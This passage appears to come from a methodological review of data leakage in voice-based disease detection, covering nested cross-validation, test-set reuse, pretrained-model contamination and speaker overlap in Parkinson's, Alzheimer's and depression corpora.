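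The random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, gives a team more results to pick from. A neural network starts from random values, so training it twice on the same data with different seeds gives two somewhat different classifiers. If the accuracies scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 seeds will score about 81% on average. A team can avoid picking the best seed by reporting the mean over all of them or by letting all the versions vote. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ADReSS system that trained 50 random forests (each one a collection of decision trees) and took the majority answer. The system used only short strings of letters from the transcripts and equalled the accuracy of the competition's winner.

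Copying recordings before setting aside the test set leaks test data into training more directly. The Oxford Parkinson's data have about three times as many recordings of patients as of controls, and many algorithms give too little weight to the smaller group. A common remedy is oversampling, which here would mean using each control recording three times. If the team does this before moving a random fifth of the recordings to the test set, about 96% of the control recordings in the test set will have an identical copy in the training set, and the classifier can label these correctly by memorising the copies.

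Some oversampling programs create artificial recordings by blending similar ones instead of copying them, so a training example may be partly made from a test recording. Augmentation, which adds noise to recordings or changes their speed to create more examples, has the same effect if it comes before the split. Splitting the data first and altering only the training set prevents both problems. Speaker overlap is a related form of leakage, since two clips of one voice are alike even when neither is a copy.

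Normalising, which puts features on a common scale, also leaks information from the test speakers if the team calculates that scale from all its speakers. Vabalas and colleagues name this as a possible further source of bias but did not test it. The bias should usually be small, because the calculation ignores the diagnoses and so can't favour features that happen to match them. Teams still have a practical reason to use only the training speakers, because a clinic with one new patient has no test group to average over.

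### Nested cross-validation

A small study needs its speakers for training, for choosing settings and for testing. Nested cross-validation lets it use everyone for all three, though never for choosing and testing in the same round. It puts one cross-validation inside another. With 40 speakers, five outer parts and four inner ones, it runs like this:

In the first outer round of nested cross-validation with 40 speakers, researchers set aside speakers 1–8 for testing and use speakers 9–40 to choose features and settings. They run four inner rounds, validating on speakers 9–16, 17–24, 25–32 and 33–40 in turn and training each time on the other 24 of these 32 speakers. They keep the settings with the best average validation result, then select features and train again on all of speakers 9–40 with those settings. Finally, they test the model once on speakers 1–8.

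OUTER ROUNDS 2-5
  Do the same, testing on 9-16, 17-24, 25-32 and 33-40.

RESULT
  Average the five outer test scores.
```

The team also has to repeat feature selection in each inner round, using only that round's training speakers. The selected inner scores are too high because the team picks the best ones, but the team never reports them. For 49 combinations of settings, the scheme trains 5 × 4 × 49 = 980 classifiers to choose among them and five more to test the choices. This is quick for logistic regression but slow for a large neural network.

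The selected features may differ across the five outer rounds, so the average measures how well the whole procedure works. To get one classifier for use in a clinic, the team runs the procedure once more on all 40 speakers.

In *Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences*, Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta (2024) compared nested cross-validation with three alternatives. They began with recordings from women who had worn a voice monitor in daily life, some healthy and others with a voice disorder linked to damaging use of the voice. Each woman contributed one set of 48 features, averaged over her days of recording, so no speaker could appear on both sides of a split. They drew 136 patients to match the 136 controls and repeated every analysis 500 times.

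Two of the schemes chose features by their accuracy on the test speakers. One was a single split, with 70% of the women for training and 30% for testing, and the other was ordinary tenfold cross-validation. The remaining two chose features on separate validation speakers. One was a three-way split that reserved 15% of the women for one final test, and the other was nested tenfold cross-validation. The first two schemes gave higher accuracies, but these fell as the sample grew from 25 pairs to 125, while those of the other two rose. More training data should help a classifier, so the fall is a sign that the figures from the smaller samples were inflated.

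Ghasemzadeh and colleagues then simulated data, with 5,000 runs for each comparison. In one experiment, all 20 features were random and the program kept the best two. With 50 patients and 50 controls, about one run in twenty gave an accuracy of at least 76.7% with the single split, and at least 62% with nested cross-validation. In another experiment, two of the 20 features differed between the groups by 0.8 standard deviations. With 100 pairs, the single split found both features about 20% of the time, compared with about 80% for nested cross-validation. A paper could therefore misidentify which aspects of the voice a disease affects.

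The single split of Ghasemzadeh and colleagues was biased because it used the test speakers to choose features, not because it split the data only once. Vabalas and colleagues kept test speakers out of every choice and found a single split unbiased. However, a single test set is less precise than nested cross-validation. The unbiased three-way split needed at least 200 pairs to detect two moderately useful features reliably, while nested cross-validation needed 100.

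Ghasemzadeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up both kinds of single split. That is good advice for corpora of about a hundred speakers. With several thousand, one test set gives a precise enough estimate, and leaving it unused until the end is simpler than getting every step of a nested procedure right. The exact sample sizes depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that features are unrelated to one another, which is rarely true of speech features.

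### One test set for a whole field

Nested cross-validation protects only the choices that the program makes inside the loop. If a team sees a disappointing result, changes its features and runs everything again, the test speakers have influenced the new features. A whole field can do the same without anyone breaking a rule. One group publishes a method that scored well on a public test set, the next group adopts it because of that score and adjusts it, and later groups keep only the adjustments that raise the score. Ng and colleagues count this as leakage even if nobody trains on the test data.

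Research on Alzheimer's disease is especially exposed to this problem because its studies often use the same recordings. The Pitt recordings are the field's most widely used English benchmark, according to *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026), and the competition datasets ADReSS, ADReSSo and ADReSS-M all derive from them. Of the 14 studies of speech and text tabulated in *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026), 13 use Pitt or a dataset derived from it. The ADReSSo test set has 71 recordings, according to *DiDOTS* (2024), and is not much larger than the ADReSS test set.

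*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes how much reusing a test set can distort measured accuracies. Let n be the number of test cases and t the number of classifiers tested on them. The largest error in the measured accuracies grows only as √(log t / n) if researchers fix all t classifiers in advance, but it can grow as fast as √(t / n) if each new classifier can depend on earlier scores.

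The faster growth comes from the test scores, which reveal some information about the correct diagnoses. In an extreme case, someone with no classifier submits 21 random lists of diagnoses for the 48 ADReSS test speakers and learns each list's score. They reverse every diagnosis in the lists that scored below 50%, then take the majority diagnosis for each speaker. After the reversals, each list is right about 56% of the time on these speakers, and the majority vote is right about 70% of the time. On any other speakers, the vote would be right half the time.

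The formula √(t / n) describes the worst case, which is not how researchers work. Feldman and colleagues point to ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Hundreds of published results on ImageNet use the same test set of 50,000 photographs, yet the best models still did well on new photographs that other researchers collected in the same way. One explanation is that ImageNet's 1,000 possible labels make the answers harder to infer from scores. Even a deliberate attack by Feldman and colleagues gained only about 3 points from 5,000 attempts.

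ADReSS lacks both of ImageNet's advantages because it has only two labels and a thousandth as many test cases. By the worst-case formula, 12 uses of its test set are as risky as 12,500 uses of ImageNet's. Measuring how much of the improvement on ADReSS since 2020 is spurious would still require recording new speakers under the same protocol and rerunning the published methods on them.

The full Pitt corpus is not a fresh test for a model developed on ADReSS, because many of the same people are in both. In the study of paired language models, the researchers had to remove the shared transcripts and check for shared speakers before using the two datasets together. Competition organisers can reduce tuning to the test data by revealing less about entrants' scores. In one scheme that Feldman and colleagues describe, entrants get a new score only when they beat the previous best by a clear margin.

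### Models that may already contain the test

Test data can also get into training through a pretrained model. A large language model is trained on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and a team that uses one to classify transcripts rarely knows everything in that text. If the test transcripts were there, the model was trained on the test set before the team began, which is called contamination.

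In ordinary speech recognition, there is direct evidence that test sentences appear in text used to train language models. For *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a public text collection that developers use for this training. They found 6,873 of the 11,126 test and development sentences in LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks, and 10,388 of the 32,796 in the English part of Common Voice, a corpus of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The overlap arose because the two corpora draw on Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia, which are also in the Pile.

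To measure the effect of contamination, Tseng and colleagues trained pairs of language models from scratch. The models in each pair were alike except that one had 82 books containing LibriSpeech test sentences mixed into its training text. The contaminated models gave those sentences a higher probability, and training on more text did not dilute this effect. However, speech recognisers built on the contaminated and uncontaminated models had almost the same error rates.

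The evidence for clinical corpora is much weaker. Huang and colleagues warn that Pitt and ADReSS "may overlap" with the training data of language models, and they note that three studies using such models did not report on this risk. One of the three scored above 90% on ADReSSo. This is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that any model was trained on the transcripts.

One reason to doubt this is that access to Pitt is restricted. *Beyond Plain Demos* (2025) notes that DementiaBank, the archive that holds it, forbids users to redistribute the raw data or upload them to other platforms. A program that gathers text from the open internet should not find the data unless someone has broken the terms or quoted transcripts at length in a paper. A model would also gain much more from transcripts with the diagnoses attached than from the words alone.

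If contamination did occur, it would affect some methods more than others. The paired-model study classifies transcripts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and perplexity shifted in the experiments of Tseng and colleagues. Outsiders would struggle to detect contamination in a finished model. Tseng and colleagues found that the leaked sentences had slightly higher probabilities in public models trained on the Pile, but the same was true in simple models that had never had access to them, because the sentences happened to be more predictable. A team can avoid the problem by testing on recordings made after the language model's training ended.

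## When the same speakers appear in training and test data

Reported accuracy can be far too high when the training and test sets contain clips of the same people, even if the team chose all its features and settings using only the training data. The classifier can get the diagnosis right by recognising the speaker instead of the disease, which researchers call identity confounding.

Voices are easy to tell apart because people differ in the size of their vocal folds, the shape of their mouth and throat, their accent and how fast they speak. Acoustic features reflect these differences as well as any trace of illness. Each speaker has only one diagnosis. In the imagined corpus of 100 speakers with 25 segments each, all 25 segments from one healthy woman are labelled "control", and a recording-level split puts about 20 of them in the training set. On the remaining five or so, the nearest-neighbour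 method will be right whenever the closest training segment is also hers, even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

Suppose a program recognises the speaker in a share q of the test segments, and labels the rest as accurately as it would label strangers, with accuracy p. Its accuracy under speaker overlap is then

q + (1 − q)p.

If q is 0.9 and p is 0.6, the accuracy is 96%. If p is 0.5, the level of guessing, the accuracy is still 95%. An accuracy in this range is therefore almost no guide to how the program would do on new patients.

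### Four walkers and a simulation

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with an example about walking speed. One healthy person always walks at 1 metre per second and another at 0.4, while one person with Parkinson's disease always walks at 0.6 and another at 0.2. Slow walking is therefore a weak sign of the disease. A rule that classifies slow walkers as having Parkinson's is right about the faster healthy person and the slower patient but wrong about the other two, so its accuracy on new people is about 50%.

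Now suppose there are ten records of each person, and they are split without regard to who they came from. To classify one record at 0.4 metres per second, the algorithm can use nine others at exactly that speed, all labelled healthy. It reaches 100% accuracy this way.

Saeb and colleagues then ran a simulation to find out when the inflation is largest. They generated each measurement from the equation

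y(s, r, n) = a·β(s) + b·u(s, n) + c·v(s, r, n) + d·ε(n).

| Term | Meaning | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| y(s, r, n) | Feature n in record r of subject s | 10 features, 100 records per subject, 4 to 32 subjects |
| a·β(s) | Effect of the disease; β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people | a = 0.5, so the groups differ by 1 |
| b·u(s, n) | What is peculiar to the person and the same in all their records | b from 0 to 2 |
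| c·v(s, r, n) | Variation from one record of a person to the next | c from 0 to 2 |
| d·ε(n) | A shift that affects everybody's feature n equally | d = 0.1 |

The u and v terms are random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each combination of b and c, Saeb and colleagues trained random forests on half the data and tested them on the other half, splitting either by record or by subject. They also tested every classifier on ten newly generated people, which gave the true error.

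The equation shows why differences between people easily obscure the effect of the disease. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the average squared distance between two records over the ten features is 5 if they come from the same person, 25 if they come from two people with the same diagnosis, and 35 if the diagnoses differ. If the training set contains other records of the person being tested, the nearest neighbour of a test record is therefore almost certain to be one of them.

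With few subjects, raising b greatly increased the error under the subject-wise split but not under the record-wise split, because there the classifier had already trained on examples from nearly everyone. The subject-wise error stayed close to the true error at every number of subjects, while the record-wise error was far too low. The gap was widest with the fewest subjects. Four people are easy to tell apart by ten features, but 32 are harder because some will resemble each other. A larger group also gives the classifier more chance to learn what patients have in common.

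Many records per person should also widen the gap, because they give the classifier more examples of how each person's measurements vary. Saeb and colleagues did not test this, since they fixed the number of records at 100. With one record per person, the two kinds of split are the same, so there is no inflation. Speech corpora tend to have few people and many records. TORGO, for example, has about 1,100 utterances per speaker.

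Saeb and colleagues found a similar result in real data, using phone sensor recordings of 30 people to identify which of six activities, such as sitting or climbing stairs, a person was doing. The error was about 2% under the record-wise split, even with only two people in the data. Under the subject-wise split, it was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. Everyone did all six activities, so recognising the person did not reveal the activity. The record-wise error was lower because the classifier had trained on examples of how that person sits and climbs. Speaker overlap can therefore inflate accuracy even when a speaker's label changes from one recording to the next.

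Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from several records per person. Of these, 28 split the data by record and 34 by subject. Among the 47 papers that reported a usable accuracy, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13% for subject-wise splits. These studies used wearable sensors and smartphones, so the count is not direct evidence about speech research. The difference in error is only suggestive, because the two groups of studies worked on different problems.

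### An experiment on depression

Comparing published studies cannot isolate the effect of speaker overlap, because the studies also differ in many other ways. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) isolated it in a controlled experiment on DAIC-WOZ, a corpus of depression interviews with 189 participants. The 56 participants who scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire count as depressed. Yeh and colleagues removed the interviewer's speech and joined every five consecutive utterances into one segment, which gave 6,545 segments.

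They divided the participants at random into groups of 151 and 38. The 38 supplied 1,428 segments, and Yeh and colleagues split each person's segments in half. One half, 714 segments, was the test set throughout. They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each:

- The set without overlap contained only segments from the 151 other participants.
- The set with overlap contained 4,403 of those segments and the remaining 714 segments from the 38 test speakers.

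The training sets were the same size and the test segments were identical, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the 714 exchanged segments. The training set with overlap includes more speakers, up to 189 instead of 151, but a quarter more speakers could hardly explain differences as large as those below.

Yeh and colleagues used three kinds of model. One added a simple classifier to the final output of wav2vec 2.0, another combined the outputs of all its layers, and the third joined embeddings from XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec, with the eGeMAPS features. They tested each with the pretrained model frozen (left as it was) and fine-tuned (trained further on the depression data). They also measured how often a model could identify which of the 38 people was speaking, where guessing would be right 2.6% of the time.

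| Model | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with overlap | Speaker named correctly, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec, final output, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec, final output, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| The same with adversarial training | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| wav2vec, all layers, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| The same with adversarial training | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |
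| XLS-R and eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

Speaker overlap raised the accuracy of the two fine-tuned wav2vec models by 39 and 28 percentage points. The formula q + (1 − q)p, where q is the rate of correctly identifying the speaker and p is the accuracy without overlap, accounts for nearly all of this increase. It predicts accuracies of 96.3% and 98.5%, compared with the measured 97.65% and 98.31%.

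The frozen model does not fit the formula, since it identified the speaker 96% of the time but was right about depression only 77% of the time. Its embeddings contained information about identity, but the classifier on top was too simple to turn it into a diagnosis. Embeddings that distinguish 38 people may still be hard to sort into two groups, because the depressed speakers may be scattered among the others. Fine-tuning probably helped by rearranging the embeddings so that a simple boundary could separate the speakers by diagnosis. A model that recognises voices well therefore does not always gain accuracy from speaker overlap, but one with enough freedom to memorise the speakers will.

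Yeh and colleagues tried to prevent this with adversarial training. They added a second classifier to identify the speaker, and trained the rest of the network to predict depression while making that classifier fail. In the simpler fine-tuned model, this reduced speaker identification from 91% to 67%, while accuracy in predicting depression with overlapping speakers fell by only three points. Accuracy on new speakers rose by about four points in this model but fell by about four in the all-layers model, so adversarial training did not consistently help.

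After the adversarial training, speakers could still be identified 67% of the time, about 25 times the rate expected by chance, so most of the identity information remained. This method is therefore a poor substitute for using different speakers in the training and test data. Yeh and colleagues conclude that signs of depression and of identity are "deeply entangled" in these models, but the experiment does not establish this, because another method might separate them.

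### How far the depression result goes

The best accuracy on new speakers, 70.31%, is barely higher than the 70% that a program would get by always answering "not depressed", which is the correct label for 133 of the 189 participants. The comparison is rough, because the 70.31% is a share of segments rather than participants, and the test segments may have a different mix of labels.

One row of the published results suggests the mix of classes in the test data. An adversarially trained XLS-R model had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077, whether or not speakers overlapped between the training and test data. If a program gives every segment the same answer, and that answer is correct for a share p of the segments, its sensitivity for that answer is 1 and its precision is p. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.7077 for p = 0.5476. The model apparently gave every test segment the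 same answer, which was correct for about 55% of them. Accuracies of 58.74% and 70.31% are about 4 and 16 points higher than a constant answer would achieve.

Neither margin is reliable, because an accuracy near 70% on 38 speakers could be off by up to 15 points either way. The experiment also used a single random division of the participants. It therefore doesn't establish how well the models detect depression in speakers who weren't in the training data. The effect of speaker overlap is much better supported, since both conditions used the same test segments and the differences were 28 and 39 points.

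The models may have recognised either the speakers' voices or the conditions in which they were recorded. Each participant gave one interview, so two segments from the same person share a room, a microphone position and a day as well as a voice. A program that recognised a background hum would have scored as well at "speaker identification" as one that recognised the voice. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) looks for such cues outside the speech in five corpora, including DAIC-WOZ. Separating the two explanations would require interviews with the same people on different days in different rooms. The distinction hardly matters for a clinic, because neither a new patient's voice nor their recording session is in the training data.

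Yeh and colleagues present the condition with overlap as a model of "repeated diagnosis", in which a clinic already has recordings of a returning patient. It is a poor model because there was only one interview per person, so a person's label never changed. A program could therefore always be right by recognising the speaker and repeating the label from training. In a clinic, the same strategy would misdiagnose a returning patient who had recovered.

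Yeh and colleagues cite recent depression detectors with accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5%, but their own models passed 90% only when the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. This is a reason to check how the earlier teams split their data, though it does not show that those teams let speakers overlap.

### The Oxford Parkinson's recordings

Many teams have used the Oxford data, in which each person supplied six or seven recordings. If a team splits the recordings at random for tenfold cross-validation, the chance that a given test recording comes from a speaker who is absent from the training set is less than one in 100,000.

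The team that released the data reported an accuracy of 91.4% in 2009. Later figures were higher. In *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals*, Vaiciukynas, Verikas and colleagues (2017) list one of 99.49%, or 194 of the 195 recordings, and three studies from 2009 to 2014 that reported 100%. They suspected that the accuracies were so high because the teams had not kept each person's recordings together when splitting the data. They based this on the papers not mentioning such a split, which is a good reason for doubt but does not prove that the speakers overlapped.

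Vaiciukynas and colleagues note that Sakar and Kursun had already tested the Oxford data both ways in 2010. Accuracy was 92.75% when one recording was left out at a time and 81.53% when one person was left out at a time. Always answering "Parkinson's" is right for 75.4% of the recordings, so the advantage over a constant answer shrank from 17 points to 6.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison using AUC, which the surplus of patients does not inflate. They used one form of logistic regression, which shrinks or drops weak features, and changed only whether all of a speaker's recordings stayed in the same one of the five cross-validation parts. The AUC was 0.892 when a speaker's recordings could be split between parts and 0.693 when they were kept together. A bootstrap over speakers gave a 95% interval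 of 0.09 to 0.33 for the difference. The interval excludes zero but is wide because there are only eight controls.

An AUC of 0.693 is still better than guessing, so the Oxford recordings seem to contain some sign of the disease. Yuan and colleagues also kept each speaker's recordings together when they compared six ways of searching for features and classifiers on these data. They report average balanced accuracies between 0.79 and 0.82. These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because each search tried 3,000 candidates and chose among them by their score on the same folds.

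Speaker overlap explains much of the gap between these results and 100%, but perhaps not all of it. With overlap, Sakar and Kursun reached an accuracy of only 92.75%. The rest of the gap could come from classifiers that are better at memorising individual speakers, or from choosing features and settings using the test recordings.

Vaiciukynas and colleagues also made their own recordings, of 64 patients and 35 controls speaking Lithuanian, and changed their software to keep all of a person's recordings together. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of patients missed equals the share of controls wrongly classified as patients. Their best combination of features had an equal error rate of 19% with a studio microphone and 23% with a phone. Sensitivity and specificity were therefore about 80%, well below the results that had made the Oxford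 data famous.

Near-perfect accuracies on the Oxford data continued to appear. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*, which reviewed the field in 2025, cites two studies that reported 98.97% and 96% using tenfold cross-validation. In their 2025 review, *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that 28 of 47 papers on voice used the Oxford data. They add that the same speech samples "often appeared in both the training set and testing set", but they do not count how many papers this affected.

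### Predicting severity instead of a diagnosis

Overlap can distort results even more when a program predicts how severe the disease is. A widely used dataset contains 5,875 recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's disease, or about 140 per person. The participants recorded sustained vowels at home every week for six months. Programs are trained to predict a patient's score on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS), either in total or for the part on movement.

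The scores change slowly, and clinicians rated each patient only at the start, after three months and after six months (*Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson's disease severity from longitudinal speech*, a 2026 study of the same recordings). A program that recognises a patient from the training data therefore already has a close estimate of that patient's score.

In *Adaptive regression model for Parkinson's disease diagnosis from speech signals*, Essam, Balat and colleagues (2026) tested models on these data in two ways. Their best model, a large collection of randomised decision trees, had a mean error of 0.015 points on the movement score and 0.035 points on the total. When they left out one speaker at a time, the same type of model had errors of 7.21 and 9.12 points, several hundred times as large. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that predicting the average score for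 everybody, which ignores the voice altogether, gives a mean error of 8.91 points on the total, slightly lower than the 2026 model's error for new speakers.

Essam and colleagues state in their methods that no patient was in both the training and the test set, but their discussion contrasts the leave-one-speaker-out errors with a "recording-level evaluation", which would allow the same patient in both. The results fit a recording-level evaluation. A leave-one-speaker-out test trains on 41 patients, more than the main test would have had if it had kept patients apart, so its errors should have been similar or smaller. Instead, its error was 7 points, compared with 0.015 for the best model in the main test. It also used 16 features instead of that model's three, but this could not plausibly explain so large a difference.

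Overlap may not be the only cause of the tiny errors. With other sets of features, the same kind of model had errors of 0.5 to 4.6 points in the main test, and it is unclear why three measures of vocal roughness and noise did so much better.

The differences between algorithms also suggest that the more flexible models did well by memorising patients rather than measuring their disease. Essam and colleagues found in their main test that simple linear models did poorly and decision trees did extremely well. They attribute this to a complicated relationship between speech and severity that only the more flexible models can capture. If that were right, flexible models should also do better on new patients. Datta and Miranda Soberanis checked this by running a linear model and a random forest on the same speaker-independent splits. The random forest did worse, with a mean error of 10.53 points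 compared with 8.86 for the linear model.

Essam and colleagues argue that their model is good at following patients it already has recordings of. Such monitoring is a real use, and it is one reason some researchers object to always keeping training and test speakers separate. But a random split is the wrong test for it, because the model trains on recordings made after the one it has to score. For monitoring, Saeb and colleagues recommend putting a patient's earlier recordings in the training set and later ones in the test set.

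### Overlap that is easy to miss

A careful team can leave speakers in both sets without noticing. This probably happens most often when the team cuts each interview into segments and then divides the segments between the sets. The team can truthfully write that no segment is in both sets, even though some speakers are. Dividing the interviews before cutting them avoids the problem, as long as each speaker gave only one interview.

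Repeat participants are harder to spot, because each visit usually has its own file and date. Some participants in the Pitt corpus gave several picture descriptions over the years, so a split by session can put one participant's first visit in the training set and third visit in the test set. The diagnosis may change between visits, but in many cases it will not. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, recommends checking for leakage separately at the level of patient, visit and segment.

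Augmenting the data before splitting it can also put the same speaker in both sets, because altered copies of the same recording can end up in each. Splitting first and augmenting only the training set keeps copies of test recordings out of training. But if the data were split by recording rather than by speaker, the training set would still contain the test speakers, and augmentation would add more examples of their voices.

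Splitting the data by speaker code reliably separates speakers only if each speaker has one code. Datta and Miranda Soberanis read 32 codes from the Oxford file, but the other published count is 31 people. If 31 is correct, one patient has two codes, and a program that splits by code could put that patient in both the training and test data.

Merging corpora creates the same problem on a larger scale. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) explains that teams merge corpora because single collections are so small. Each corpus numbers its speakers in its own way, so a person who took part in two of them looks like two people. Pitt and ADReSS are known to overlap, since ADReSS is a subset of Pitt. Two separate studies that recruited through the same hospital could also share patients without either team knowing. Names would reveal the overlap, but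 privacy rules keep them out of the files. A team could instead run a speaker-recognition program across the merged recordings and check any matches by ear.

Some teams avoid these mistakes by setting one data split in advance for everyone to use. *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech* (2026) uses five speaker-independent parts, balanced by gender. Each test set contains six patients and six controls.

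## Testing for speaker recognition, and the dispute over how to split the data

An accuracy from a recording-level split reflects both how well a model tells patients from controls and how well it tells speakers apart. Yeh and colleagues separated the two by training each model with and without speaker overlap. Chaibub Neto and colleagues developed a permutation test that works without changing the recording-level split. The test shuffles the diagnoses among the speakers, which removes their link to the disease, and then measures how well a classifier can still learn the shuffled diagnoses.

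### Shuffling the diagnoses

Their toy example has four patients and four controls, with two recordings each. A recording-level split puts one recording of each person in the training set and the other in the test set. The program then deals the four "patient" labels and four "control" labels out again at random. Both recordings of a person always get the same new label. One shuffle looks like this:

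| Speaker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagnosis | patient | patient | patient | patient | control | control | control | control |
| Shuffled diagnosis | patient | control | control | patient | patient | control | control | patient |

Only two of the four people now labelled "patient" have the disease, so a perfect detector of Parkinson's would be right half the time. A classifier that recognises voices would do much better, because it trains on one of speaker 5's recordings, labelled "patient", and is tested on the other, which has the same label.

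The program trains a new classifier on the shuffled training labels and calculates its AUC against the shuffled test labels. It then reshuffles the labels and repeats the process with the same split, 1,000 times in the 2019 study. The resulting AUCs form the null distribution, the range of results the classifier can reach on these recordings when the labels are arbitrary. A classifier trained on the real diagnoses gives the observed AUC.

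If the null distribution is centred near 0.5, the classifier gains nothing from recognising people. If it is centred at 0.9, the classifier can learn almost any labels by memorising who has which. The p-value is the share of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real diagnoses, so a low value suggests that the real diagnoses were easier to learn than arbitrary ones. If 300 of 1,000 shuffles scored that high, p is 0.3, and there is no good evidence that the classifier learned anything about the disease, however high its AUC. If five did, p is 0.005, and the classifier probably learned something about the disease as well as about the speakers.

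Chaibub Neto and colleagues checked the method on simulated data from 20 people. When the disease had no effect on the measurements, a recording-level split gave an AUC of 0.80, but the median of the null distribution was 0.77 and p was 0.30. When they added a disease effect, the AUC rose to 0.97 and none of the 10,000 shuffles matched it. Speaker-independent splits of the same data gave AUCs of 0.57 without the disease effect and 0.95 with it.

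A null distribution can be slightly above 0.5 even if the classifier does not recognise individuals. There are 70 ways to assign four "patient" labels to eight people, and in 34 of them the real patients are unevenly divided between the two labels. A classifier can then beat guessing by detecting the disease, even though the labels are shuffled. This probably explains why the null distribution had a median of 0.55 in one simulation where people differed only by disease.

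The test also can't show how accurate the classifier would be on new patients, which still has to be measured with a speaker-independent split. Subtracting the centre of the null distribution from the observed AUC does not give the disease's share of the result, because the AUC cannot exceed 1. If speaker recognition alone gives 0.95, even a useful sign of disease can raise the AUC by at most 0.05.

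### Results on Parkinson's recordings

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to the Oxford recordings, the second UCI corpus and mPower, the smartphone study. They trained random forests on half the recordings and tested them on the other half. The null distributions were centred well above 0.5 in all three datasets and were wider for the two UCI sets, which have fewer test recordings.

For the first mPower analysis, they chose 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, matched exactly by age. Each had contributed at least 100 voice recordings, which the team reduced to 13 features. The median AUC was 0.954 when the diagnoses were random (the null distribution) and the observed AUC with the real diagnoses was 0.952 (p = 0.58). The classifier therefore did equally well with random diagnoses, although an AUC of 0.95 would look like an excellent diagnostic result in a paper. The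 team repeated the analysis with 30 different recording-level splits, and p was never below 0.05. They also found no sign that the classifier detected the disease when they used a speaker-independent split.

An earlier version of the analysis, *On the analysis of personalized medication response* (Chaibub Neto, Perumal and colleagues, 2017), tested speaker recognition directly by training a random forest to identify which of 20 mPower participants had made a recording. The random forest's AUC was slightly higher than that of the classifier for Parkinson's disease, although identifying one person out of 20 should be much harder than choosing between two diagnoses.

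With more participants, both the null distribution and the observed AUC fell, because it is harder to tell 240 people apart than 22. The fall may also be partly due to the classifier having fewer recordings from which to learn each voice, since the 42 people in the second analysis had each supplied at least 50 and the 240 in the third at least 10. With 240 people, the observed AUC moved towards the upper end of the null distribution, a hint of a disease signal, but p did not fall below 0.05 in any of the 30 splits. Speaker-independent classifiers trained on 120 people also failed to detect the disease.

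The mPower participants had also done a test of how fast they could tap on the phone's screen. With 22 people, the null distribution for the tapping data was again well above 0.5, but this time the observed AUC lay in its upper tail (p = 0.014), so the classifier had learned something about Parkinson's disease as well as recognising people. A speaker-independent split of the tapping data gave weaker evidence with 22 people (p = 0.055) and much stronger evidence with 290.

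The tapping result shows that the permutation test can detect a disease signal in a group of 22, although a signal would have been harder to detect in the voice data because their null distribution was higher. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a person's voice is more distinctive than their tapping. They also point out that background noise and the distance from mouth to phone could identify participants who always recorded in the same place.

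None of this shows that speech lacks signs of Parkinson's disease. The test covered 13 features of a held vowel, recorded at home without supervision. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some signal, though they described the accuracy as not particularly high, when they reduced each person's recordings to a single set of median values and used everyone in a suitable age range. For the voice task, that was 277 patients and 96 controls.

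### Little's objection

Saeb and colleagues concluded from their simulation and phone-sensor data that a diagnostic study should keep all of a person's records on one side of the split. Max Little, who co-wrote the original work on the Oxford recordings, reviewed their paper and disagreed. Little and colleagues set out the dispute in three parts: Little's objection, the view of fellow reviewer Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team.

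Little starts from the premise that cross-validation works when the training and test examples are independent of each other and come from the same distribution. Suppose each recording is made by picking a participant at random and measuring their voice, with some random variation. The measurements then form clusters, one per person. A recording-level split divides each cluster between the training and test sets, so the sets resemble each other. A speaker-independent split puts each person's whole cluster in one set or the other, which violates the condition that both sets come from the same distribution.

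Little illustrated this with the telemonitoring data, the home recordings of 42 people with early Parkinson's disease. For one feature, each person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's. But successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. Little took this to mean that the recordings were effectively independent, and therefore that a recording-level split satisfied both conditions.

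A speaker-independent split may cause underfitting, in which a classifier fails to learn a real pattern. Suppose only one patient in a small corpus has a trembling voice. If that patient is in the test set, the training set has no examples linking a tremble to the disease, so the classifier will probably misclassify the patient. A recording-level split would have left some of the trembling recordings in the training set. According to Little, such underfitting could explain why speaker-independent splits give higher errors, and the results of Saeb and colleagues did not rule it out.

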